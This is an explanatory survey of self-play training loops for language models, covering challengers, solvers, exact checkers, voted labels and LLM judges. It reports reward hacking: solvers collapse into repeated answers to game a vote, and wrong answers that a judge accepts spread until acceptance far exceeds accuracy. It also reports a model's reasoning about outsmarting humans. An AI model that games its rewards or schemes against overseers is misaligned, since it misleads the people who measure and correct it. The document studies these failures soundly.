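Besides adding one digit per round, Lee and colleagues tried a schedule that adapts to the model. Each round included every length on which the model scored above 99%. As the model improved, it could handle several new lengths at once, and it learned to multiply 10-digit numbers in 19 rounds, compared with 41 on the fixed schedule. Larger models with one billion and three billion parameters, which had already been through general training, reached longer problems in fewer rounds than the small model.

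This schedule uses the true answers to choose the next tasks, so exact checking now affects the training as well as the final measurement. Lee and colleagues note that a developer wouldn't normally have this information and would need a substitute.

The right task difficulty depends on where the labels come from. A solver that labels its own training data needs tasks it can already do, because its mistakes would become part of the data. This is why a threshold of 99% can make sense there. When an exact checker scores every answer, mistakes are harmless and even necessary, since the solver learns nothing from tasks it always gets right, as found earlier. The most useful tasks are then frontier tasks, which the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

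### Programs that supply their own answers

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a loop that creates its own frontier tasks. One model acts as both challenger and solver. As the challenger, it writes a short Python program and an input. Running the program on that input gives the correct output, so the model doesn't need to know the answer in advance.

Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, and the input is 4. Python returns 11. The system can turn such examples into three kinds of task:

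- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it. Python accepts any input that works.
- **Induction.** The solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program. Python tests the program on further pairs that the solver has not seen.

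Python also rejects unsuitable tasks. The program must run without errors, avoid certain risky software packages and give the same output when run twice. The loop began with a single example, a program that returns its input.

The solver attempts each task several times to measure its difficulty. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the challenger's reward is 1 − s, except that it is 0 when s is 0. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver solves rarely but at least once.

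Zhao and colleagues tested the models on coding and mathematics benchmarks not used in training, and compared them with models that other groups had trained on fixed collections of problems. The table shows average scores, including those of the best fixed-task model for each starting model.

| Starting model | Before training | Absolute Zero | Best model trained on fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
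| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 (22,000 coding problems) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 (57,000 math problems) |

Compared with models trained on fixed tasks, models trained on self-written tasks scored 6.1 points higher from one starting model and 1.8 points lower from another. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat the best earlier one by 1.8 points, 50.4 to 48.6, but those two had different starting models. The fixed-task models also came from different groups with different training methods, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the tasks. They include only finished models and don't show whether training on fixed tasks had reached a plateau.

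Practice on small programs carried over to mathematics, raising the coding model's average on mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1. Larger coding models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. On tasks similar to those in training, the two larger models kept improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest appeared to level off despite a continuing supply of new tasks.

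An exact checker examines only the answer, not the reasoning behind it. During training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such self-improvement loops still need human oversight.

### Breaking and repairing real software

Short programs cover only a small part of what software developers do. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to existing software projects. Its 32-billion-parameter model alternates between adding bugs to a project and repairing them.

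The challenger explores the project, works out how to run its tests, and changes the code so that some tests fail. It then removes or weakens some of those tests to hide the bug. The solver receives the damaged project and the missing tests, which describe how the software should behave, and must repair the code.

The system accepts a bug only if enough tests pass on the original code and enough of those tests fail once the bug is in place. If the bug changes several files, restoring each file on its own must also make at least one failing test pass. This requirement excludes changes unrelated to the bug.

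A repair succeeds only if all the tests pass. Before running them, the system restores the original test files, so the solver can't succeed by editing the tests. It also deletes the project's history, where the solver could otherwise look up the correct code. Failed repairs become new tasks, because a project with a half-finished repair contains a more complicated bug than the original.

The reward for the challenger again depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

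- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The table compares the two reward rules for a valid task, assuming eight attempts.

| Successful attempts out of 8 | Reward in *Absolute Zero* | Reward in Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 |

Both rules favour tasks that the solver gets right once in eight attempts. GRPO makes its largest update when half of the attempts succeed, so both rules favour harder tasks than those that change the solver most in a single step. This may still be sensible because a harder task leaves the solver more to learn.

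Wei and colleagues tested the model on two collections of real software problems. Training raised the share it solved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731.

They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on fixed tasks, using problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Both runs used the same software projects and training settings, and the run with self-made bugs scored higher throughout training. The benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language. Only the fixed-task run included such descriptions in its training, so any advantage from a familiar format would have favoured that run.

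A second comparison is closer to a test of harder tasks. Wei and colleagues trained a solver only to repair bugs, using a fixed collection from earlier self-play runs. It did worse than the full loop, which kept writing new bugs. Both runs used the same kind of task and check, so the difference must have another cause. The full loop could have done better because its supply of bugs kept changing or because it also practiced writing them. Training only on writing bugs made the model worse at solving problems, but writing bugs might still help when combined with repair.

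These results support training on new tasks from the start over training on a fixed set. Wei and colleagues don't claim that either fixed-task run had reached a plateau, so the results don't establish that new tasks can restart a solver that has stalled.

### How much the difficulty rule matters

The reward rule made little difference in either experiment. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B only as a solver; it still wrote the tasks but received no reward for their difficulty. It averaged 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method, so about 80% of the improvement did not depend on training the challenger. In the software experiment, Wei and colleagues rewarded the challenger for any valid bug, regardless of difficulty, and the result was almost as good.

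Wei and colleagues suggest that the success rate is too noisy for the challenger to learn much from. A bug that the solver can repair 5% of the time is close to ideal under their rule. But eight attempts would all fail about 66% of the time, and the challenger would then receive the same penalty as for an impossible bug. Even an accurate rate doesn't show what made the task hard.

Difficulty may still matter despite these results. In both experiments the challenger and the solver were the same model, so the tasks could change as the solver improved, even without a reward for difficulty. The instructions also mattered. When Wei and colleagues told the model only to add a bug, it mostly changed single lines, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and these easy bugs gave the worst results. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. The best version also had it undo past changes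 to the project, which produced more realistic and varied bugs.

Task variety also affected scores in *Absolute Zero*. The challenger's prompt normally included some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. Without those examples, the average score fell from 46.8 to 43.8, and with only deduction tasks it fell to 43.3. Both changes lowered the score more than leaving the challenger untrained did. A developer with an exact checker would therefore do well to widen the range of tasks before refining the reward for difficulty.

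### Statements with formal proofs

Formal mathematics uses the same setup with the kind of checker that Chen and colleagues rank as strongest. The challenger writes a mathematical statement in a formal language, the solver tries to prove it, and a proof checker examines every step. Zhao and colleagues cite Minimo, a 2024 system that trains a model to write such statements together with a model to prove them.

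Unlike a Python task, a new statement doesn't need an answer key, because the proof checker can confirm a valid proof that nobody has seen before. But when the solver fails to prove a statement, the checker can't tell whether the statement is false or just too difficult. With a reward like the one in *Absolute Zero*, the challenger gets nothing unless at least one proof succeeds. This avoids rewarding false statements, but it also gives no reward for true statements that are beyond the solver's current ability.

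A proof checker also does not assess whether a statement is interesting. A challenger could make a simple fact hard to prove by adding many irrelevant conditions, and the solver would gain little from proving it. Proofs in ordinary language, such as those in DeepSeekMath-V2, don't need a formal statement but do require a judge.

### Where new checkers come from

All these loops can check answers easily because of how they construct the tasks. A program can calculate any sum, Python can run any suitable program, and when the challenger damages a working software project, the original version is a correct solution. Many useful tasks can't be checked this easily. For example, an assistant that handles a refund may have to ask for confirmation first and report back afterwards, and the task description may mention neither.

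In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can write the missing checkers. Their system gives a coding model the task and its starting files and has it write a program to check the result. The model doesn't see a correct solution or any attempt at the task. The system also provides a list of the evidence the checker will have, a library of rules from fields such as law and finance, and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is to test the required outcome and leave open how the solver reaches it.

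Zhang and colleagues compared these generated checkers with the official ones on several benchmarks. Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks carried out through typed commands, was among the hardest. The table shows how often the generated checkers gave the correct verdict on 33 of its tasks, counting a missing verdict as wrong. The other seven systems used the same model without the additions.

| What the checker examined | Correct verdict | Veritas | Seven other systems |
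|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Accept | 45% | 30% to 42% |
| No work at all | Reject | 97% | 64% to 94% |
| Incomplete or damaged work that the official tests reject | Reject | 89% | 63% to 91% |

The generated checkers' main error was rejecting correct solutions. On one task, two other models working without Veritas wrote checkers that required a guessed exact answer. The task's data were not enough to calculate that answer, so the checkers rejected the reference solution. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Veritas wrote more checks and rejected more correct work when the nine principles were removed, and its agreement with the official verdicts fell below that of the plain system.

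Official checkers more often made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong solutions. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues cut short or altered the reference solutions, and the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 results. A review by hand found that 34 of these still met every requirement, but the other 10, from six of the 33 tasks, did not. In another benchmark, a data-processing test gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to an unknown customer. In a third, the tests for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed.

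The contrast partly results from how Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks. They excluded any task whose official tests rejected the reference solution, which removed the clearest cases of excessive strictness. They also cite a review, conducted before the release of SWE-bench Verified, in which 93 developers flagged 61.1% of 1,699 software tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. Official tests can therefore start out too strict, and those that pass such a review are more likely to be too lenient.

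If a checker rejects every correct solution to a task, the solver's measured success rate is zero and the difficulty rule discards the task as too hard. That wastes the task but doesn't teach the solver anything false. If a checker accepts wrong solutions, the task can appear to have the right difficulty while the solver learns to repeat its mistakes.

Harder tasks make lenient checking more damaging. Suppose a checker accepts 45% of correct attempts and 11% of wrong ones, roughly the rates for Veritas in the table. If the solver succeeds half the time, about 80% of the accepted attempts are correct. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, that share falls to about 18%, because many more of the attempts are wrong. This illustration is rough, since the 11% includes some missing verdicts and a checker that is wrong about one attempt will often be wrong about similar ones.

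A checker that is good enough for easy tasks may be too weak for frontier tasks, even if its error rates stay the same. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used their generated checkers to train a solver. They plan to test whether checkers that agree more closely with the official verdicts lead to better rounds of self-improvement.

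## Raising task difficulty when no exact check exists

Without an exact checker, a loop that writes harder tasks needs another source of labels. The easiest to obtain is a vote among the solver's own answers, but the vote becomes less reliable as tasks get harder because the solver makes more mistakes.

### Training on split votes

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a loop of this kind for mathematics. The challenger and the solver start as copies of the same model, and each iteration has three stages:

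1. **Training the challenger.** The challenger writes questions, and the frozen solver answers each one ten times. The challenger earns the most when half of the answers agree.
2. **Choosing the questions.** The updated challenger writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
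3. **Training the solver.** The solver trains on these questions with GRPO. An answer scores 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

The challenger's reward for a question is:

r = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − c/B)

Here p is the share of answers that match the voted label, B is the number of questions in the batch, and c is the number of those questions worded similarly to the one being scored, including that question itself. Without the last term, the reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when three or seven agree, and 0 when all ten agree. If a quarter of the batch has similar wording, the last term lowers the reward for each of those questions by 0.25.

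With an exact checker, p would be the share of answers that are right, but here it is only the share that agree, and those may all be wrong. The loop also discards unanimous votes, which are usually the most reliable, because the solver would learn nothing from them. Lee and colleagues' addition models instead labelled only sums they could almost always get right.

### Gains by iteration

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, taken from the paper and the *R-Zero* project page. All four solvers are Qwen3 base models, and the 8B results cover three iterations.

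| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.77 | 32.71 | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| Iteration 1 | 27.39 | 39.19 | 48.06 | 53.39 |
| Iteration 2 | 27.15 | 39.20 | 48.44 | 53.84 |
| Iteration 3 | 25.05 | 37.03 | 49.07 | 54.69 |
| Iteration 4 | 25.15 | 38.27 | 46.52 | – |

The first iteration produced 84% of the 4B model's peak gain and 76% of the 8B model's. The 4B model lost 2.55 points in the fourth iteration. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models can run longer before they decline, but that size doesn't prevent the decline.

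The small gains after the first iteration are uncertain. *R-Zero* gives the 4B model's final score as 49.07 in one place and 49.93 in another, a difference almost as large as the 1.01 points the model gained between the first and third iterations. The results on general knowledge are even less certain. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, the 4B model gained 14.15 points according to the project page but 4.89 according to the paper, mainly because the two list different scores for the untrained model.

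Training the challenger helped at first. The 4B solver scored 48.06 after the first full iteration, compared with 44.36 when an untrained challenger wrote the questions. Removing the filter on agreement lowered the 4B model's mathematics average from 49.07 to 47.35 and its average on general benchmarks from 31.15 to 26.69, just above the untrained model's 26.34.

### When the most frequent answer is wrong

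To see how the labels changed, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three iterations and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The table also shows how well the first-iteration solver did on each set, as a measure of difficulty.

| Questions from | First-iteration solver's accuracy | Accuracy of voted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Iteration 2 | 53.0% | 69.0% |
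| Iteration 3 | 47.0% | 63.0% |

The questions got harder, but by the third iteration more than a third of the labels were wrong. GPT-4o can also make mistakes, particularly on hard questions, so the true fall in label accuracy may be smaller. With 200 questions per set, the drop from 79% to 63% is too large to be chance, though the last step from 69% to 63% might be.

An example shows how a wrong label affects training. A car drives to a town at 30 kilometres an hour and returns by the same road at 60. Its average speed is 40, because the slower leg takes twice as long, but a solver could easily average the two speeds and get 45. Suppose the solver answers 45 five times, 40 three times and something else twice. The voted label is 45. The table compares the resulting GRPO updates with those from an answer key.

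| Answer | Times given | Update with the voted label | Update with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (wrong) | 5 | +1.00 | −0.65 |
| 40 (right) | 3 | −1.00 | +1.53 |
| Others (wrong) | 2 | −1.00 | −0.65 |

The challenger gets the highest possible reward for this question, and the question passes the filter. Training then makes the right answer less likely. If the solver answers 45 seven times and 40 twice on a similar question in the next iteration, agreement with the label rises from 50% to 70%, while true accuracy falls from 30% to 20%. Once eight answers agree on 45, the filter removes such questions as too easy, and the mistake stays in the model.

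The average score can still rise while this happens, because most of the labels are right. Huang and colleagues describe the labels' falling accuracy as a possible limit on the method. It is a plausible cause of the decline in the fourth iteration, but the label measurements stop at the third.

R-Zero can also prepare a model for training on human data. For the 4B model, training on labelled math problems alone gave an average score of 48.99. Two iterations of R-Zero followed by the same labelled training gave 51.34, but three iterations gave only 49.62. The third iteration raised the solver's own score but made it a worse starting point for further training.

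### Collapse under self-agreement

R-Zero changes the questions and the labels together. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) kept the questions fixed, so it shows the effect of voted labels more directly. At each training step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 16 math problems 32 times each and earned a reward for every answer that matched the current vote. A comparison run used the true answers instead.

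The two runs improved at a similar rate at first. With both the MATH training problems and a set of old AIME problems, training on voted labels led to about the same peak accuracy on held-out competition problems as training on true answers. That peak was roughly double the untrained model's accuracy.

The third training set, called DAPO after the method it was published with, has 17,398 harder problems. On this set, the run with voted labels peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run with true answers kept improving slowly. At its peak, the voted-label run reached about 75% of the true-answer run's final performance. A full pass through the problems takes almost 1,100 steps, so the collapse began before the model had seen every problem once.

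During the collapse, agreement among the answers suddenly rose as accuracy fell. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree. The model was exploiting the vote, just as a model can exploit a judge.

Shafayat and colleagues then trained only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. They chose these either by the untrained model's true success rate or by how strongly its answers agreed; the second method requires no answer key. With either choice, the model kept improving without collapsing for three passes through the smaller set, again almost 1,100 steps and about twice as long as the full run took to reach its peak. Accuracy was comparable to that from training on the whole set with true answers.

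The easier set probably helped because its votes are more reliable. But it is also smaller, so training repeats each problem more often, which may also have a stabilising effect. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on 30 competition problems, the model settled on one answer to each and then stopped changing, because identical answers give no training signal. Training on a random third of the DAPO problems would show how much of the easier set's benefit comes from its difficulty rather than its size.

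A small set of labelled problems, 1% of the training data, was also enough to show when to stop training. Using fixed labels voted by the untrained model kept training stable and reached about the same accuracy, so updating the labels as the solver changed had brought little benefit. R-Zero falls between fixed and continually updated labels, since it keeps its labels fixed within an iteration and replaces them in the next.

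Harder tasks are supposed to get a solver past a plateau, but in these loops with voted labels they led to collapse, and making the tasks easier fixed it.

Comparing the solver's answers with a different model's may reveal mistakes that the solver makes consistently. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the challenger for questions on which three solvers disagree. Two are the solver from R-Zero's first iteration, sampled with different amounts of randomness, and the third is a small Llama model. The new solver scored 1.34 points higher on average than R-Zero's first iteration on competition-level mathematics, but some of the gain may come from its one extra iteration of training.

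### The same skill in new words

Besides poor labels, repetitive questions may help explain why R-Zero stops improving. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's questions became more repetitive even as its repetition penalty fell. One reason is that the penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the challenger can return to earlier questions without losing any reward. The penalty also compares only wording, so it can miss questions that require the same math. For example, a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits may lead to the same pair of equations as one about the wheels of different vehicles.

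R-Diverse changes what the system compares. A coding model translates each question into a short program that would solve it, replacing specific things such as apples with general variables. A second model turns the program into a list of numbers, so that programs with similar steps get similar lists. The system stores these lists from every iteration and calculates a penalty for each new question:

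penalty = ½ × max(0, s_max − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, s_mean − 0.25)

The similarity to the closest stored question is s_max, and the average similarity to all stored questions is s_mean. If these are 0.8 and 0.35, the penalty is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. The average matters because a question can differ from every earlier one and still belong to a topic the challenger has already covered heavily. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data to keep it from forgetting what it has learned.

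The 4B solver improved over five iterations, whereas R-Zero peaked after three:

| Mathematics average | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| R-Zero, 3 iterations | 49.07 | 54.69 |
| R-Diverse, 3 iterations | 50.68 | 55.40 |
| R-Diverse, 5 iterations | 52.59 | 56.46 |

After the same number of iterations, R-Diverse was ahead of R-Zero by 1.61 and 0.71 points, but its larger advantage is that it could continue for longer. Li and colleagues kept the voted labels, so unreliable votes alone can't explain why R-Zero declined after its third iteration. The method does get outside help from a 7B coding model, which is larger than the 4B solver, but that model only compares questions and doesn't supply answers.

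### A shrinking range of topics

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) describes a related problem. Once a challenger finds a few types of question that reliably earn high rewards, the reward gives it no incentive to write others, so the range of topics narrows.

His system, Prism, first sorts about 12,500 problems from the MATH training set into 128 groups by meaning. It then assigns each new question to the nearest group and keeps a running count, n, of recent questions in that group. The challenger's reward is:

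r = g(p) × (1 + 5e^(−n/m))

Here m is the average count across all groups, and p is again the share of answers that match the vote. g(p) is highest when p is 75%, and zero when p is below 50% or above 90%. When p is 75%, a question from an unused group scores 6, one from an average group about 2.8, and one from a group with three times the average count about 1.2. A question with p outside the 50–90% range scores zero, however rare its topic. Prism also replaces the challenger with a copy of the latest solver at the start of each iteration, so that the challenger's old tendencies don't accumulate.

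Prism was more accurate than five other self-improvement methods on six of seven mathematics benchmarks. It beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on AMC, a set of competition problems, and by 3.68 on Minerva Math, which covers university-level science and mathematics. These are two of its larger gains, and they measure final accuracy, not how many iterations improved the model.

Mishra attributes the gain to the wider range of topics, but Prism also favors questions with 75% agreement, versus 50% in R-Zero. Voted labels are likely to be more accurate at 75%, which could explain part of the gain. Prism needs an existing collection of problems to define its topics, although it doesn't use their answers.

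### No new information in the loop

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a broader explanation in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that a loop can produce endless new tasks without giving the solver anything more to learn. The challenger, solver and judge often start from the same weights, so everything they write comes from one source.

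Their argument depends on separating structure from noise. Suppose a model with limited size and computing time has to describe some data X as briefly as possible. It looks for the description P that minimises:

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the description, and the second measures what remains unpredictable. The learnable information is the length of the best description. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has almost none because one short rule covers it, and a sequence of coin tosses has almost none because no rule helps predict it. A text in an unfamiliar language has much more, since its grammar and vocabulary take a long description but make the text easier to predict. The amount also depends on the model, because data that looks random to a small model may have structure that a larger one can learn.

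A closed loop can still create useful practice. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A challenger can therefore write a factoring task and know the answer without being able to solve the task itself. This turns knowledge the model already has into something it can learn from, but only up to a limit. Liu, Qi and colleagues propose three ways to keep going:

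- Use each improvement in the solver to improve the challenger and judge, so that all three keep pace.
- Increase the model's size or the length of its reasoning as the tasks become richer.
- Bring in outside material chosen to suit the solver's current weaknesses.

To measure learnable information, they trained models on the generated tasks and added up how much each model's prediction error on the data fell between first seeing it and the end of training. They used the coding tasks from *Absolute Zero*. Over repeated iterations, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of growing, the solver got worse, and the tasks collapsed into a few patterns. Python checks those tasks, so wrong labels from voting can't explain these results.

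This supports the diagnosis more than the three proposed changes, because the experiments measured existing kinds of loop and did not train a system with those changes. Liu, Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure is new, and that a model can learn structure in data without getting better at the task.

### Adding documents or human examples

SPICE, a 2025 system, brings in documents. The challenger writes a question from a passage, and the passage supplies the answer, so the label no longer depends on the solver's vote. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give its reward for a valid question as:

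r = exp(−(V − 0.25)² / 0.02)

V is the variance of the results, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the answers are right. A question the solver gets right 80% of the time scores about 0.67, and one it always gets right scores about 0.04.

Yu and colleagues' own system, R-Few, instead uses human examples, drawing 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The challenger receives zero to five of these examples before writing a question. The solver trains on a mix of human and generated questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones. The labels for the generated questions still come from voting.

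The table shows averages over nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole WebInstruct collection.

| Method | Outside material | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few (1%) | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few (5%) | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
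| General-Reasoner | 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Both SPICE, which uses documents, and R-Few, which uses human examples, improved on R-Zero. The smaller solver gained more from documents, and the bigger one gained more from the larger set of human examples. The differences between SPICE and R-Few are small, and Yu and colleagues took the SPICE scores from its own report instead of running it themselves, so the comparison doesn't establish which is better.

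The table compares finished models and doesn't show how many iterations each gain lasted. Yu and colleagues report that R-Few reached its plateau later than R-Zero. Mishra objects that the human examples draw the questions towards the topics people chose, and that the method needs labelled data throughout training.

Documents can also help with tasks that have no single right answer. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a challenger writes research, planning and writing tasks based on Wikipedia articles. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the article, writes a list of criteria, and grades the solver's response against them. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information.

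For example, a task might be to explain why a bridge closed. A judge with the article could require the answer to include the year, the structural fault and the inspection that found it. The solver can't work these out from the task alone, so even a judge of equal ability has an advantage. Kwan and colleagues describe this gap as the source of new learnable information, following Liu, Qi and colleagues.

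The experiments compared SCOPE with GRPO training on about 9,000 prompts that people had selected. The first three rows show averages over eight open-ended benchmarks, and the last three show averages over seven sets of short factual questions.

| Solver and type of task | Before | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
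| Qwen3-8B, open-ended | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, open-ended | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, short answers | 45.9 | 52.4 | 56.4 | 59.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, short answers | 54.0 | 58.1 | 59.5 | 61.8 | 60.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B, short answers | 40.0 | 42.9 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 48.6 |

All six averages rose in each of the three iterations, and SCOPE ended ahead of the comparison run on five of them. The short-answer results are the better evidence of held-out accuracy because those questions have known answers, although a model decided whether the responses matched them. The open-ended scores depend entirely on a model's judgement. SCOPE also trains the solver to search, so part of the improvement comes from finding information more effectively.

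With a frozen challenger, progress stopped after the first iteration. This is good evidence that updating the tasks mattered, because the judge was frozen in both cases. But three iterations may be too few to reveal the judge's limits. *J-Zero*'s run with a frozen judge also improved for about that long before stalling, even though its tasks kept getting harder.

SCOPE's difficulty reward for the challenger is highest when the average grade is one half. With right-or-wrong answers, this means half succeed and half fail, but with a list of criteria, every response might satisfy the same half. All the grades would then be equal, and GRPO would have no training signal. Selecting tasks by the spread of their grades, as *J-Zero* does, would avoid this problem.

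Kwan and colleagues also needed two safeguards. Without a check that tasks related to the article, the challenger wrote generic ones that still earned a reward. Without a penalty on length, the solver wrote longer and longer responses because the judge tended to favour them. They found that the quality of the criteria limited the method more than the judge's ability to apply them did.

### Finding hard tasks without training a challenger

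Training a challenger takes time and requires a model whose weights the developer can change. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, replace this training with a search. A frozen model writes 2,000 tasks and then proposes a changed version of each. The solver attempts the new version several times to measure how much its answers disagree. The system accepts the change with probability

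min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β))

where r is the difficulty score and β controls how selective the search is. The system always accepts a harder version. If β is 0.2 and the score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, it accepts the change 37% of the time, which keeps some easier tasks in the mixture. After several such steps, the solver trains on the resulting tasks with voted labels.

After three rounds, accuracy was competitive with R-Zero's after three iterations, and training took 52% to 61% less time. The search was useful, because solvers trained on the frozen model's unmodified tasks did worse. The time saving is harder to interpret, because the R-Zero runs with Qwen models used larger pools of questions. The results also don't show whether the method could keep improving for longer than R-Zero, which peaked at the third iteration with the 4B model.

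Because the task writer stays frozen, it can be a commercial model that the developer can't train. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task writer improved the solver further, though some of that gain comes from the stronger model's knowledge.

Deng and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of the method where the search samples hard tasks perfectly, the solver's single answers approach the accuracy of the original model's majority vote, even on difficult mixtures of tasks. The proof does not show that the solver will learn answers the original model could not produce. If the original model's majority vote on the car problem is 45, the proof shows only that the solver will answer 45 more consistently.

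*G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended tasks, where answers often differ too much for a vote. It uses hints to build pairs of answers for preference training, so it doesn't need a judge. This avoids errors from voting and judging, but a pair is useful only if the hint led to a better answer. Removing the judge does not seem to remove the plateau. *G-Zero* peaked at the second iteration in the comparison with *J-Zero* described earlier, although that comparison comes from *J-Zero* itself, which presents the competing method.

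## How training exploits the errors of a stronger judge

A judge can score tasks that have no exact checker and no usable vote, and a stronger judge makes fewer mistakes. But the remaining mistakes become more common during training, because the solver is rewarded for every wrong answer the judge accepts. A judge that is accurate on the solver's answers before training can therefore become unreliable once training begins.

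### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose a solver gets a certain problem wrong every time. The judge spots the mistakes in 95% of the answers and misses those in the other 5%, so its verdicts on this problem are right 95% of the time.

The solver then trains with GRPO on groups of eight answers. About a third of the groups contain at least one answer that the judge wrongly accepts. If there is exactly one, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each rejected answer −0.38, the same values it would give if the accepted answer were correct. The mistake that the judge misses becomes more common with each update, until it appears in every answer. The judge, which hasn't changed, then accepts every answer and is wrong each time.

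This is judge exploitation, which researchers often call reward hacking. Measuring it requires true answers that play no part in training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the solver's accuracy as:

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × F − accuracy × M

F is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and M is the share of right answers it rejects. Since F can't rise above 1, the difference can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong.

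Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter solver on GSM8K by rewarding answers that the solver itself judged correct, using an answer format that left little room for reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between the two reached 74 points, close to the maximum of 80 possible at that accuracy. When the solver could write out its reasoning, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap was only about 9 points. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by three points and the gap hardly changed.

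By the same formula, harder tasks leave more room for exploitation, just as they make a lenient checker more damaging.

Researchers measured this effect before language models became common judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a scoring model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and trained smaller scoring models to imitate it. When they trained a language model to get higher scores from one of the smaller models, the large model's scores for its answers rose at first and then fell. The peak was generally higher when the smaller model had more parameters.

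### Twelve pairings of judge and solver

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested ready-made language models as judges. The solvers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems, respectively.

Wang then trained them with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" when a frozen, reference-free judge was asked whether a solution's final answer was correct. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Wang ran 12 of the 16 possible pairings.

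In the table, the judge's skill is the chance that, before training, it scores a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Depth is the rise in the share of wrong answers accepted, divided by the largest possible rise. For example, if a judge accepts 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later, the depth is 31/84, or 37%. The later figures for acceptance and depth come from steps 101 to 150.

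| Solver | Judge | Judge's skill | Wrong answers accepted | Depth | Best change in accuracy (points) | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (33%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% to 99% | 98% | +1.5 | 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% to 86% | 82% | 0.0 | 25% |
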